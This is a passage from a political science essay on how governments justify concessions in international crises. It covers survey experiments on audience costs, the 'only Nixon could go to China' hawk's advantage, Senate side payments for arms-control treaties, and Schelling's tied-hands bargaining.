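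More recent polls also suggest that Chinese people will accept a bargain if it doesn't look like submission. According to China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), a plurality would support negotiating over China's claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that a survey of 2,506 mainland adults found the public "ready to deal but not back down". Respondents wanted the United States to treat China as an equal in trade.

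### Six kinds of justification

One way leaders can justify a concession is to redefine the goal so that the concession seems to achieve it. Khrushchev did this when he said he had sent the missiles only to protect Cuba. In *Win-Win Deescalation*, Koo and Quek (2024) tested similar claims in China during the trade war with the United States. They call these claims "win frames" because a government uses them to present its own retreat as a victory. Some win frames persuaded Chinese participants that China had won, and these reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government for backing down.

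A leader can also justify a concession by promising to achieve the goal later. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in China, one about a hypothetical dispute and one that reminded people of recent events. Participants approved more of their government's restraint when the government promised future success. Khamenei's image of a wrestler who gives way for technical reasons but still means to win is a justification of this kind.

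A leader can also justify a concession by saying that the facts have changed. In 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported that Americans punished a president less for abandoning a threat if he said that new information had changed his mind. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this again in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), with 2,226 people in six groups. Some read about a president who abandoned a threat to repel an invader, and others about one who broke a promise to stay out of the war. Half of the people who read about a reversal also read that the president gave new information as the reason.

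New information helped in both cases, but more when the president abandoned a threat. Levy and colleagues found that participants in that case even rewarded him for changing course. This suggests that people can see a well-explained retreat as good judgement, but the effect depends on them believing the president. In a real crisis, the new information might be secret intelligence that opponents could call an excuse.

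Leaders can also appeal to a value that matters more than winning the dispute, such as the country's development or the "peaceful identity" in Quek and Johnston's experiment. Even a value that sounds hostile to compromise can work. Weiss and Dafoe found that reminding Chinese citizens of the injustices they had suffered together at the hands of foreign powers also increased approval. Such reminders may help because they show that the leader shares the audience's grievance and is not conceding out of sympathy for the other side.

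Besides arguing for a concession, a leader can offer a substitute action that is milder than the one threatened. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, points out that leaders often do this, for instance by imposing sanctions after threatening military force. Most earlier research on audience costs had compared carrying out a threat with doing nothing. Lin-Greenberg calls the middle course "backing up" and treats it as a way to reduce the penalty for retreating. For the target of a foreign demand, however, the substitute may hurt the coercer. A government that accepts limits on its missiles could lose the deal if it also announces new sanctions against the country that demanded the limits.

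Finally, a leader can attribute a concession to a third party, as when the Chinese leader accepted United Nations mediation. The leader then appears to yield to a neutral body rather than an enemy. The Bank for International Settlements played a similar role in the German debate before the Bonn summit. This justification requires that people at home respect the third party and that the coercer be willing to let it take the credit.

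The categories overlap. For example, a leader who takes a dispute to an international court offers a substitute for force and also asks a third party to decide.

### How much can a justification achieve?

In a Japanese experiment in December 2021, Nguyen Cao asked voters to imagine that China had occupied a disputed island. Cao gave each of five groups a different reason for backing down and gave a sixth group no reason.

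| Reason the Japanese government gave | Approval | Average score (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | −0.52 |
| China's threat of economic sanctions | 22% | −0.45 |
| United Nations mediation | 35% | −0.14 |
| China's threat of war | 36% | −0.17 |
| Heavy casualties in retaking the island | 38% | −0.07 |
| Taking China to an international court | 42% | 0.08 |

Four of the five reasons raised approval by a statistically significant amount. The most successful, going to court, doubled it. Nguyen Cao suggests that voters thought Japan had a strong legal case, or liked the idea of shaming China in public. But even with this justification, most people did not approve, and the average score was barely above neutral.

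An earlier Japanese experiment can help separate the effect of the justification from the severity of the loss. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, also studied a dispute between China and Japan, but in their scenario China flew drones over the disputed territory rather than seizing it. About 45 percent of participants approved of backing down without any justification, and about 60 percent did when the United Nations mediated. Mediation added about 15 percentage points in that study and 14 in Nguyen Cao's, but it produced majority approval only in the earlier study, where Japan had lost no land.

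The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different scenarios and participants. Still, it suggests that a justification can add a fairly similar amount of support to a small concession and a large one, and that this may be enough to make only the small one acceptable. A leader whose concession starts at 21 percent approval probably needs better terms as well as a better justification.

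Economic justifications also worked better in China than in Japan. Citing the cost to development helped the leader in China, but citing the threat of Chinese sanctions made almost no difference in Japan. Nguyen Cao offers two explanations. Japanese industry eventually adapted after China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, so voters may have felt they could withstand sanctions again. They may also have cared too much about the lost island to give it up for money. A third possibility is that yielding to an enemy's threat sounds more like surrender than protecting the country's own growth does.

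The type of commitment matters too. In *Reneging on Alliances*, Quek, Souva and Xu (2023) found that people punished democratic leaders less for breaking a promise to an ally when keeping it would have been costly. But several ways of avoiding blame that work for leaders who abandon a threat did not work for those who abandoned an ally. If the same is true of a target's public, a concession that sacrifices a friendly country will be harder to excuse than one that only gives up a claim against an enemy. Khrushchev had this difficulty with Castro, though his audience was a communist party, not an electorate.

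### When do foreign threats help a leader concede?

Experiments give conflicting results on whether foreign threats make it easier for leaders to back down. American threats made it harder for a Chinese leader, but a Chinese threat of war made it easier for a Japanese leader. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2022) also found that a threat from the other side could reduce public disapproval of backing down.

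One plausible explanation is that the threat affects how the leader can justify backing down. The Japanese government presented its retreat as a way to avoid a full-scale war, a reason many voters could respect, and Nguyen Cao notes that Japan has strong anti-war sentiment. In the Chinese scenario, the leader gave way to the United States, a rival power intervening in a dispute with Japan, which people may have seen as humiliation by an outsider. The two experiments also differed in country, wording and stakes, so it's impossible to tell which difference mattered.

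Some evidence also suggests that foreign military pressure can make the Chinese public more cautious. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports that Chinese participants became less supportive of using force, especially an outright invasion of Taiwan, after learning about Western military measures against Russia. But these measures were aimed at Russia, and no Chinese leader had to yield to them. People may learn from another country's experience that a war would be damaging and still resent a direct threat to their own country.

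The safest reading is that a coercer's threat can persuade people that conflict is dangerous, but that a public demand for obedience can cancel the benefit. A coercer might therefore let the danger become clear while giving the target another reason to cite for conceding.

### What happens when both governments claim a win?

A leader's justification must compete with what the other government says. Koo and Quek found that when the United States used the same win frames as China, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort to de-escalate, even when the United States was the one backing down. An American retreat did not necessarily convince Chinese participants that their country had won.

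This result helps explain why American accounts of the settlements in 1962 and 2015 hurt Khrushchev and Zarif at home. Two leaders who both tell their publics that they won may need to claim different victories. The coercer's silence about the settlement could help the target more than slightly better terms would.

The other government can also make a concession easier to accept at home. In *Untying Hands*, Quek studies a dispute in which one state has made it politically hard for itself to back down, and its opponent tries to restore its freedom to concede. Quek tested a counterthreat, reassurance and an appeal to norms, and found that these strategies could reduce both public disapproval of backing down and the damage that people thought it did to their country's reputation. The opponent might, for example, promise not to follow a concession with a new demand, or say that responsible countries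 show restraint.

A concession from the coercer may persuade a domestic audience more than the words of the target's leader. In *Deescalating a Trade War*, Quek and Yeung (2026) studied how the United States and China could respond to each other's concessions, whether with one of about the same value, a smaller one or a larger one. Their experiments show that the size and order of these steps affect how feasible de-escalation is at home. A target's leader who can point to something the coercer gave in return has less need to invent a victory.

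### Does a good excuse weaken the next threat?

A justification that frees a leader to concede can also make that leader's threats less believable. For the invented leader from earlier, fighting over an island would be 10 points worse than giving it up, but retreating after a public threat would bring an audience cost of 15. If the leader can reduce that audience cost to 6 by accepting United Nations mediation, retreat becomes the better choice, and a rival who expects this can ignore the threat.

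In general, the threat commits the leader only if a − j is greater than d. Here a is the audience cost without a justification, j is the amount a justification removes, and d is how much worse fighting is than giving up the island. With a at 15 and d at 10, any justification that removes more than 5 points undoes the commitment. The leader can then avoid an unwanted war by giving up the island, but can no longer rely on the threat to deter one.

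Quek's experiments show that the opponent can also supply the justification. He calls audience costs "dynamic and malleable". A leader may think a vow never to yield is binding while the other side is already working to make it easier to break.

The trade-off depends on what the rival expects. A justification that nobody foresaw does not weaken the threat in advance, but once a leader has used it, foreign governments can expect to hear it again. Governments may therefore want to save a good excuse until they need it and avoid revealing it beforehand.

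A leader can also recover support at home without recovering a reputation abroad. Kohama, Quek and Tago found that strategies that reduced the loss of domestic support from backing down also reduced the damage that Japanese people thought it did to Japan's reputation, but generally did not reduce the damage to Japan's reputation among outsiders. A target that has successfully justified a concession to its own citizens may still face another demand from a coercer that now expects it to give in.

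Leaders can reduce public disapproval of a concession by avoiding explicit threats beforehand. Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after their government had explicitly threatened force, but approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Vague language makes a leader look somewhat tough and leaves more room to concede. But foreign governments should take vague threats less seriously, because a leader can drop them without losing support at home.

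### From survey participants to generals

Most of these experiments ask people about a territorial dispute in which their leader decides not to use force. Many foreign demands instead require a country to give up something it already has, such as the uranium Iran had enriched or the missiles Khrushchev had delivered. People who would forgive a leader for not starting a fight might object more strongly to dismantling something their country had built and paid for. Nguyen Cao's scenario comes closer to this kind of loss, and it also had the lowest approval.

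Participants also read only one explanation, once, and nobody argued against it. Nguyen Cao notes that governments usually give several reasons, not just one as in his experiment. These might reinforce each other, or they might sound like excuses. In Iran in 2026, state television cut off the president while he was making the government's case. The gains of 14 to 21 points in Japan probably reflect what a justification can achieve under good conditions more than what it would achieve against an organised opposition.

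Another problem with the Chinese results is that participants may not have answered honestly. According to China Leadership Monitor, people who fill in an online survey in China never learn who the researchers are or whether the government can see their answers. If fear raised approval equally in every group, comparisons between the groups would still be valid. But participants who read an official justification also learn which answer the government wants, so caution could explain some of the apparent persuasion.

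Chan and Quek (2024), in *Managing Nationalism*, tested arguments that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it. They worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless the government's attempt to persuade them was obvious. Patriots may have been following their government's lead more than weighing its argument, which may be enough for a leader who needs only public compliance.

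A justification would not be enough for senior officials who help set the official line. Kertzer's comparison of elites and ordinary citizens gives some reason to think that both respond similarly to the same scenario. But a general whose missiles are to be destroyed has more at stake than a survey participant, and may know that the "new information" is not new. He may also have heard the coercer's threat directly, and then a story about United Nations mediation will not hide it from him. To win over such officials, a leader may need to offer a side payment as well as a justification.

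## Can hawks concede more safely than doves?

The same justification can succeed for one leader and fail for another, because people at home also consider who gives it. In February 1972 President Richard Nixon, who had built his career on opposing communism, went to Beijing to meet Mao Zedong. The visit was a success at home, and Americans still say that only Nixon could go to China. The saying means that a hawk can make peace with an enemy at less political risk than a dove. Political scientists call this the hawk's advantage.

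### What a hawk's concession tells voters

In *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1995 working paper, published in a journal in 1998), Cukierman and Tommasi explain hawks' advantage in terms of information. Governments have specialists to advise them, so they usually know more than voters about how a policy will turn out. In the model, each voter's preferred policy is c + γ, where c is the voter's own taste and γ is the effect of outside circumstances, such as how likely a given handover of land is to bring peace. The governing party prefers t + ε + γ, where t is its traditional leaning and ε is a shift in its internal politics. Voters know t and see the party's proposal, but cannot observe ε or γ.

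Voters have to guess how much a proposal reflects circumstances and how much it reflects the party's own leaning. When a party that likes compromise proposes one, its leaning is enough to explain the proposal, so voters learn little about the circumstances. They have more reason to think that circumstances favour the same compromise when a hawkish party proposes it.

Suppose a country has 100 chances to concede something, and conceding would serve the national interest in 50 of them. A dove concedes in all 50 good cases and in 40 of the bad ones. A hawk concedes in 27 of the good cases and 3 of the bad ones. When voters see the dove concede, they should think there is a 56 percent chance (50 out of 90) that the concession is wise. For the hawk, the chance is 90 percent (27 out of 30). Voters who insist on at least a 75 percent chance will support the hawk's concessions and reject the dove's,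 even though the dove makes more of the good ones.

Cukierman and Tommasi expect hawks' advantage in making concessions to matter most when a policy change is large and rare, needs majority approval and will show its results only much later. One of their examples is Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister who gave the Sinai peninsula back to Egypt after a decade of opposing any trade of land for peace. For moderate changes, they expect the party that always favoured the policy to carry it out.

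*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter 1998) distinguishes disputes about information from disputes about values. A hawk's concession can settle only the first kind. People who reject any dealings with the enemy on principle, as some Iranian opponents of the 2015 nuclear agreement did, have no reason to accept a deal just because a hawk made it.

Hawks may also have an electoral reason to negotiate. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two distrustful states that try to learn, over two rounds, whether they can cooperate. Goldfien credits Schultz with the point that diplomacy moves a hawkish party towards the political centre, which may appeal to the median voter. A dove who negotiates may only confirm suspicions that they are soft.

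But hawks tend to want agreements less. The hawk in the example passes up 23 good chances to concede. In Kreps and colleagues' formal model, a strong hawk never signs an arms treaty, because the deepest cut he would accept is smaller than the smallest cut the foreign state requires. A moderate hawk will sign one and has no trouble winning support for it at home, but neither do moderates or moderate doves. And if hawks regularly made peace, voters would stop thinking of them as hawks.

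### How large is the advantage?

Mattes and Weeks tested the idea in a series of survey experiments, reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). They ran one of these on 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017 (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Participants read about a fictional president in 2027 whose country was competing with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly gave him a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and made him a Democrat or a Republican. In half the versions he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he kept the existing policy.

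The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and by 12 for a hawk, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Participants then learned how China had responded. If China exploited the gesture, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support, while the dove still did worse than if he had done nothing. Participants were more confident that the gesture was in the national interest when a hawk made it, and they were more likely to see him as a moderate. The experiment therefore supports both explanations of the hawk's advantage.

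The hawk still lost support at first, so his reputation only reduced the risk. In the experiment he acted on his own initiative, but when a foreign power is threatening the country, voters may think a hawk conceded out of fear. A hawk is also more likely to have publicly vowed never to yield, which would add an audience cost. The experiment tested neither possibility, and its results are hard to apply to real leaders. In 2018, for example, Mattes and Weeks thought Donald Trump's reputation might help him win support at home for talks with North Korea, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical.

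### The ratification premium

Doves do sometimes get agreements approved, but Kreps and colleagues argue that they have to concede more at home than hawks do. If Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, they write, he could have gone to China too, "but his ticket would have been more expensive." They call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

In their model, the president and a few defence specialists in the Senate know whether the foreign state will keep its side of a treaty, but most senators do not. A very dovish president would like to cut weapons even if the other side cheated, so the president's signature is poor evidence that the treaty is safe. An endorsement from a specialist who would never accept unsafe cuts is better evidence. In the invented example, an adviser who endorsed only the dove's 50 good concessions would let voters accept those and reject the other 40.

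Defence specialists in the Senate tend to be more hawkish than other senators, so they can demand something from the president in return for endorsing a treaty. Kreps and colleagues argue that the endorsement can still persuade other senators, because a specialist would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Other senators can see what the president conceded, and if the concession was moderate, they infer that the specialist thinks the treaty is safe. The president usually agrees to weapons or military spending that the treaty does not cover, since a senator who traded an endorsement for an unrelated favour would lose credibility on defence.

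Their evidence is a comparison of two pairs of treaties with Moscow. Each pair includes one treaty under a Republican president and one under a Democrat.

| Treaty | President | Main payment to hawks | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I missile defence treaty (1972) | Nixon, Republican | New submarine and bomber, which Nixon already wanted | Approved, 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | Military spending growth of about 4 percent | Withdrawn |
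| SORT (2002) | Bush, Republican | Almost nothing | Approved with no votes against |
| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation | Approved, 71–26 |

Nixon did have to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who demanded investment in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But he had asked for extra Trident money before concluding the SALT I agreements, and his adviser Henry Kissinger later said these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway."

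Obama had to give up far more at home for New START than George W. Bush did for SORT, though the treaties were fairly similar. Bush negotiated SORT in five months, and it relied on an older treaty's inspections. Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered." New START had its own inspection system and a lower limit on deployed long-range warheads, 1,550 instead of 1,700 to 2,200. But it counted each bomber as a single warhead, so by some counts Bush's cuts were deeper.

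The comparison is imperfect because Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and Republicans had electoral reasons to deny Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues admit that partisanship and sincere hawkishness are very hard to tell apart. Still, some objections to New START matched their theory's predictions. Senator Jeff Sessions, for example, argued that people who want to abolish nuclear weapons will not negotiate effectively about them.

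### The test ban of 1963 and the failure of SALT II

Presidents were making promises in return for endorsements before SALT. In 1963 John F. Kennedy signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better detection of Soviet cheating. Kennedy promised all four. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat whose endorsement Kreps and colleagues consider crucial, supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

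Jimmy Carter was less successful with SALT II. He bargained with Senator Sam Nunn over military spending after failing to win over Senators Henry Jackson and Howard Baker. To please Jackson, Carter had put Jackson's protégé, General Edward Rowny, on the negotiating team. Rowny resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had helped Carter pass the Panama Canal treaties but wanted to run for president in 1980, and he came out against SALT II in June 1979.

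Carter's spending increase did not fully satisfy Nunn either. Five days after Carter announced it, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him complaining that America's military position was slipping. Carter also risked losing supporters on the left. In March, three senators had urged him not to violate the spirit of the treaty by building up weapons it did not cover.

Delay made the treaty harder to ratify. Kreps and colleagues cite Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book on the debate and thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II in mid to late August. Then a public argument over a Soviet brigade in Cuba slowed the hearings and made senators more suspicious of Moscow. An offer to senators that might have been enough in the summer was too small by the end of December, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

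Safeguards also failed to save the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests as well. President Bill Clinton promised to maintain the weapons laboratories and the ability to resume testing, but the Senate rejected it 51 to 48 in 1999. Only 7 percent of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty.

### Do the payments cancel the restraint?

A side payment in weapons offsets part of a treaty's cuts. Suppose a dovish president wants to cut military effort by 20 units and the endorser will accept a cut of 12. The president can agree to cut 20 units of the weapons the treaty covers and add 8 units of other weapons. The net cut is 12, the same as under a treaty that cut only 12 units with no side payment. Kreps and colleagues point out that a committed dove's total military effort can even exceed a moderate dove's, although the committed dove's treaty makes deeper cuts.

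How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. The 1963 ban ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, and the safeguards did not bring back the radioactive fallout. But the United States carried out more tests underground after the treaty than it had in total before it, so the ban did little to slow the design of new weapons. The payments are easier to justify for New START. The money for modernisation did not raise the limit on deployed warheads or weaken the inspections, and Obama agreed that some of the spending was necessary anyway.

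A coercer should be able to accept the target's leader compensating hardliners at home if it wants to remove a particular danger, but not if it wants to weaken the target overall. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra military spending that Carter and Obama offered hardliners. In principle, a foreign government could also demand limits on activities outside the treaty, which would leave the target's leader with fewer ways to compensate hardliners.

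### Why a few endorsements can outweigh public opinion

A poll in December 2010 found that most Americans supported New START, but about two-thirds of the Republican senators who voted opposed it. Their colleagues' views seem to have mattered more to these senators than public opinion did. "When he talks, we listen," Senator Lamar Alexander said of Jon Kyl, the Republican whom Obama courted most. During the SALT II debate, Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter the subject was so complicated that "you look around for somebody you can trust."

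Elizabeth Saunders, one of the three scholars behind the ratification premium, develops this point in her book *The Insiders' Game* (2024). She argues that even in a democracy, decisions about war and peace depend heavily on bargaining among elites such as advisers, legislators and military leaders. Most voters pay little attention to foreign policy until respected insiders disagree in public. A president who wins over the right insiders may therefore prevent a public controversy as well as gain votes in the Senate.

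Obama also looked for such people outside the Senate. Former officials from Republican administrations, including James Baker and Brent Scowcroft, supported New START, as did General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Goldfien, citing Saunders, notes that elected doves often have reason to appoint hawkish advisers to improve their public image. But an adviser whose approval reassures the public can also do a lot of damage by withholding it.

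### When the advantage fails

A hawk's own supporters may feel betrayed if he makes concessions. During the Moscow summit of 1972, Nixon's aide Alexander Haig expected trouble from the Republican right but thought "they have nowhere else to go." Four years later, Ronald Reagan gave them an alternative. He attacked the policy of easing tensions with Moscow and nearly took the Republican nomination from Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford. Begin also met resistance from his own camp over the peace with Egypt, and Geula Cohen, a legislator in his party, left to help found a new party to its right.

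Foreign governments may not share the voters' preference for hawks, although Mao did, telling Nixon, "Those on the right can do what those on the left talk about." Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that an adversary has reason to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because it would rather keep the dove in office. Better terms from abroad could then partly replace a side payment at home.

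Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and hawks may have no advantage in autocracies. Goldfien argues that a hawkish reputation helps little where a leader does not answer to voters, so among autocrats doves should make peace more often because they want it more. Gorbachev and Sadat fit this pattern, but both succeeded, so their cases cannot show how often dovish autocrats try and fail.

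Scholars disagree about which leaders were hawks. Goldfien classifies Sadat as a dove, while Cukierman and Tommasi count him as a hawk because he led Egypt into war against Israel in 1973. In Iran, Ghalibaf's earlier opposition to nuclear compromise did not protect him from hardliners when he negotiated with Washington in 2026.

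## When a leader says hardliners forbid a concession, is it true?

When Obama needed Republican votes in the Senate for New START, Moscow could count how many he needed. Foreign governments have a much harder time checking what an army, a party committee or an angry public would refuse to accept. They often have to rely on what the leader says, and the leader has a reason to exaggerate their opposition.

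### How tied hands can win better terms

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by giving up some freedom of choice. He included the essay in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Political scientists now use "Schelling conjecture" for the idea that a negotiator constrained at home can get better terms abroad.

Schelling's simplest example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person, promising to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller's best reply is to find the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet.

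In diplomacy, a legislature can serve the same purpose as the bet. If a law limits what the president may concede, and Congress won't meet in time to change it, foreign negotiators gain nothing by asking for more. Putnam thinks Jimmy Carter and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, used the implicit threat of American hawks in bargaining with Panama. In a study of trade talks between the European Union and the United States, Meunier and her co-authors attribute the EU's frequent successes to the way its institutions constrain its negotiators.

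The invented dispute over a weapons programme shows why leaders exaggerate. Suppose the target's leader would accept limits up to 60, the coercer needs at least 40, and the two would normally meet halfway at 50. If both know that hardliners will block anything above 45, the coercer has to settle for 45 or less. The leader could do better by claiming that the hardliners will block anything above 41. A leader with no hardliners would gain even more from the same claim. But a leader who misjudges the coercer's minimum and says 38 may lose a deal that everyone could have accepted.

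Leaders can also create the opposition they complain about. Schelling describes union officials who want a $2 wage and expect an offer of $1.60. They persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The company then faces a strike that the officials can no longer prevent. Governments do something similar when they make public statements to turn opinion against any compromise. Schelling thought an observer could seldom tell whether such behaviour was calculated, intuitive or accidental. He also warned that if both sides do it, they may become committed to incompatible positions.

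### When the constraint helps and when it causes breakdown

A smaller win-set, the range of deals that people at home would accept, rules out some deals the negotiator would dislike. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that it may also rule out good ones, so the overall effect isn't obvious. Several scholars have used mathematical models to work out when the conjecture holds.

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, distinguishes governments' uncertainty about each other from uncertainty about domestic politics. If governments are unsure only about each other, a domestic constraint may or may not improve a negotiator's terms, but it doesn't make ratification difficult. If it is unclear what people at home will accept, negotiators can sign a deal that those people then reject. Even so, a constrained negotiator may do better on average than an unconstrained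 one. In *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (1996), Iida concludes that uncertainty about domestic politics is crucial to explaining why ratification fails. He also finds that the terms tend to be fairly equal when both sides are constrained.

Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, finds that if one negotiator is highly constrained and the other has only a low or medium constraint, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. But with incomplete information, as when a government can't observe how tightly its opponent is constrained, the opposite can happen. Both sides can also lose through delay. One plausible reason for the delay is that holding out is a way to show that a constraint is real.

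Most of these models assume that people at home get one chance to accept or reject a deal. Humphreys lets a rejection reopen the talks, so a legislature can turn down a deal it prefers to no deal in the hope of a better one. In his model, the constraint helps the negotiator in nearly all cases where having no agreement is damaging. The exceptions involve very impatient negotiators and disputes over things that are hard to divide.

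### Protests as evidence of a constraint

An autocrat usually has no independent legislature to cite as a constraint on concessions. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that nationalist street protests can serve the same purpose. She compared two crises between China and the United States.

In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it was a mistake. China's government allowed several days of anti-American demonstrations, in which crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing and set fire to the American consul's residence in Chengdu. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. Many people were again angry, but the government prevented protests. It released the 24 American crew members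 after 11 days, once Washington had said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death.

A government can prevent a protest more easily than it can stop one. Once a crowd has formed, people can see how many others agree with them, and they may turn on their own leaders for being weak. Breaking up a patriotic march also makes the government look as if it is defending foreigners. Allowing protests therefore makes it politically riskier to concede later, much as a public vow does. A leader who already planned to concede would have good reason to prevent protests, so doing so is a sign that the government wants to settle, and letting them go ahead is some evidence of resolve.

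Weiss found that China's handling of protests affected what American officials believed about its resolve in both the 1999 and 2001 crises. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the protests decided the outcomes. In 2001 China was holding an American crew and aircraft, which gave it bargaining power it had lacked in 1999. Allowing a protest also reveals less about a government's resolve the more firmly the government seems to control it, because it could end the protest safely. In 1999, for instance, Chinese universities provided buses for some of the demonstrators.

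### Does Chinese anger make foreigners more cautious?

*Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* (Chubb 2023) reports a summer 2022 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries and territories around China. Respondents imagined a crisis that China was handling in secret, usually one that began with a collision between ships in disputed waters. They estimated how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down, and they rated different responses by their own government. They then read that China had revealed the crisis to its public, along with news of either an official threat, a wave of online calls for war or mass street protests, and answered the same questions again.

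After China went public, participants generally thought it was less likely to back down, but more of them lowered than raised their estimate of its willingness to use force. Their views on policy shifted slightly against China's interests. Nearly 20 percent became more favourable to a military response and 17 percent became less favourable, according to the Asia Society, which published the report. At least 60 percent of answers about policy did not change.

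Street protests persuaded people that China would not back down, as Weiss's argument predicts, but they did less than the other two displays to suggest that it would escalate. Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seemed to see them as a safety valve for domestic anger. Vietnamese participants, who also live under a communist government, tended to treat online nationalism as a bluff and took street protests more seriously. All three versions also made the crisis public, so the survey can't separate the effect of Chinese anger from the effect of publicity.

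Experts took the displays more seriously. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts in nine places, including the United States, Japan, India and Taiwan. After China mobilised public opinion, the experts thought it more likely to use force, impose economic punishment and stand firm. While the crisis was secret, American experts had been the most confident that China would back down, and they were among the most likely to change their minds. Yet the experts, like the public, were more often provoked than deterred, becoming more willing to approve a military response and to resist economic punishment.

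Schelling's tactic requires the other side to believe in the constraint and then give way. Chubb's experts believed in it but did not give way. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, analysed answers from the 2022 survey and found that people who disliked China tended to think it more resolved, although the study shows only a correlation. These people may also be the least willing to compromise with China, which may be part of the reason that belief in the constraint did not lead to concessions.

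A 2012 standoff between Chinese and Philippine ships at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed atoll in the South China Sea, provides some evidence on the other side. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) argues that online anger in China drew attention to Beijing's threats and helped deter Philippine resistance. Beijing was also visibly managing the anger, which reassured Manila that the threats depended on what Manila did next. China took control of the shoal, but the Philippines later challenged its claims through international arbitration and won. In South Korea, a Chinese campaign of anger and boycotts over an American missile defence system strengthened the South Korean government's commitment to deploying it, at least in the short term.

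### Three explanations for a refusal

A leader who blames hardliners for a refusal may be telling the truth, but may also share their view and find it more diplomatic to blame them, or may have stirred up the opposition to get better terms. A coercer needs to know which is true, because a side payment to hardliners will do little if the leader also dislikes the deal. Several kinds of behaviour can help tell these explanations apart.

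| What to observe | Hardliners block a willing leader | Leader shares the hardliners' view | Leader created the pressure and uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private offers | Go further than public statements, with requests for secrecy or help at home | Match public statements | Improve when the coercer ignores the anger |
| Treatment of critics | Leader tries to win over or silence opponents of a deal, and sometimes fails | Leader promotes opponents of a deal and punishes its supporters | Official media encourage opponents, then quieten them when talks go well |
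| Public attention fades | Leader makes quiet concessions, if the public was the obstacle | Leader still refuses | Leader revives the issue or settles |
| Coercer offers help with hardliners instead of better terms | Leader is interested | Leader is not interested | Leader keeps asking for better terms |

Kennedy's secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey fits the first explanation quite well, because it went further than his public position and he kept it. Robert Kennedy's warning that some generals wanted a fight is harder to judge, because it may have been true but also put pressure on Khrushchev, who could not check it. A private offer is better evidence when the leader carries it out, or would suffer if it leaked. Otherwise the leader can make a generous offer and rely on hardliners to reject it.

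China's record on its border with India suggests that its government often chooses how much anger to display. During a 72-day standoff in 2017, it issued more than 20 official statements, and state propaganda warned that the public's patience was running short. In 2020, after dozens of soldiers died in clashes on the border, it tried to limit what the public knew. The government said less about the deadlier incident, so it probably has considerable control over public attention. But this doesn't show that it could have calmed people once they were angry.

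The Asia Society report recommends asking Chinese officials for details when they say public opinion limits what they can do. They could be asked which rivals have used nationalism against them, why the propaganda authorities can't change people's minds, and what evidence there is that Xi Jinping would prefer a different policy. Vague answers would be weak evidence against the claim, since an official may have good reason not to name rivals to a foreigner.

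Fading public attention is a poor test of this claim when the hardliners are generals or party elders, who still care about an issue after newspapers stop covering it. Whether the claim is true can also depend on which leader makes it. Iran's parliament was a real obstacle for Rouhani in 2020, but Ali Khamenei could have stopped its nuclear law and chose not to.

An invented constraint can also become real, as it did for Schelling's union officials. So evidence that a leader started a campaign of public anger doesn't show that the leader can safely end it.

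### Mistaking a real constraint for theatre

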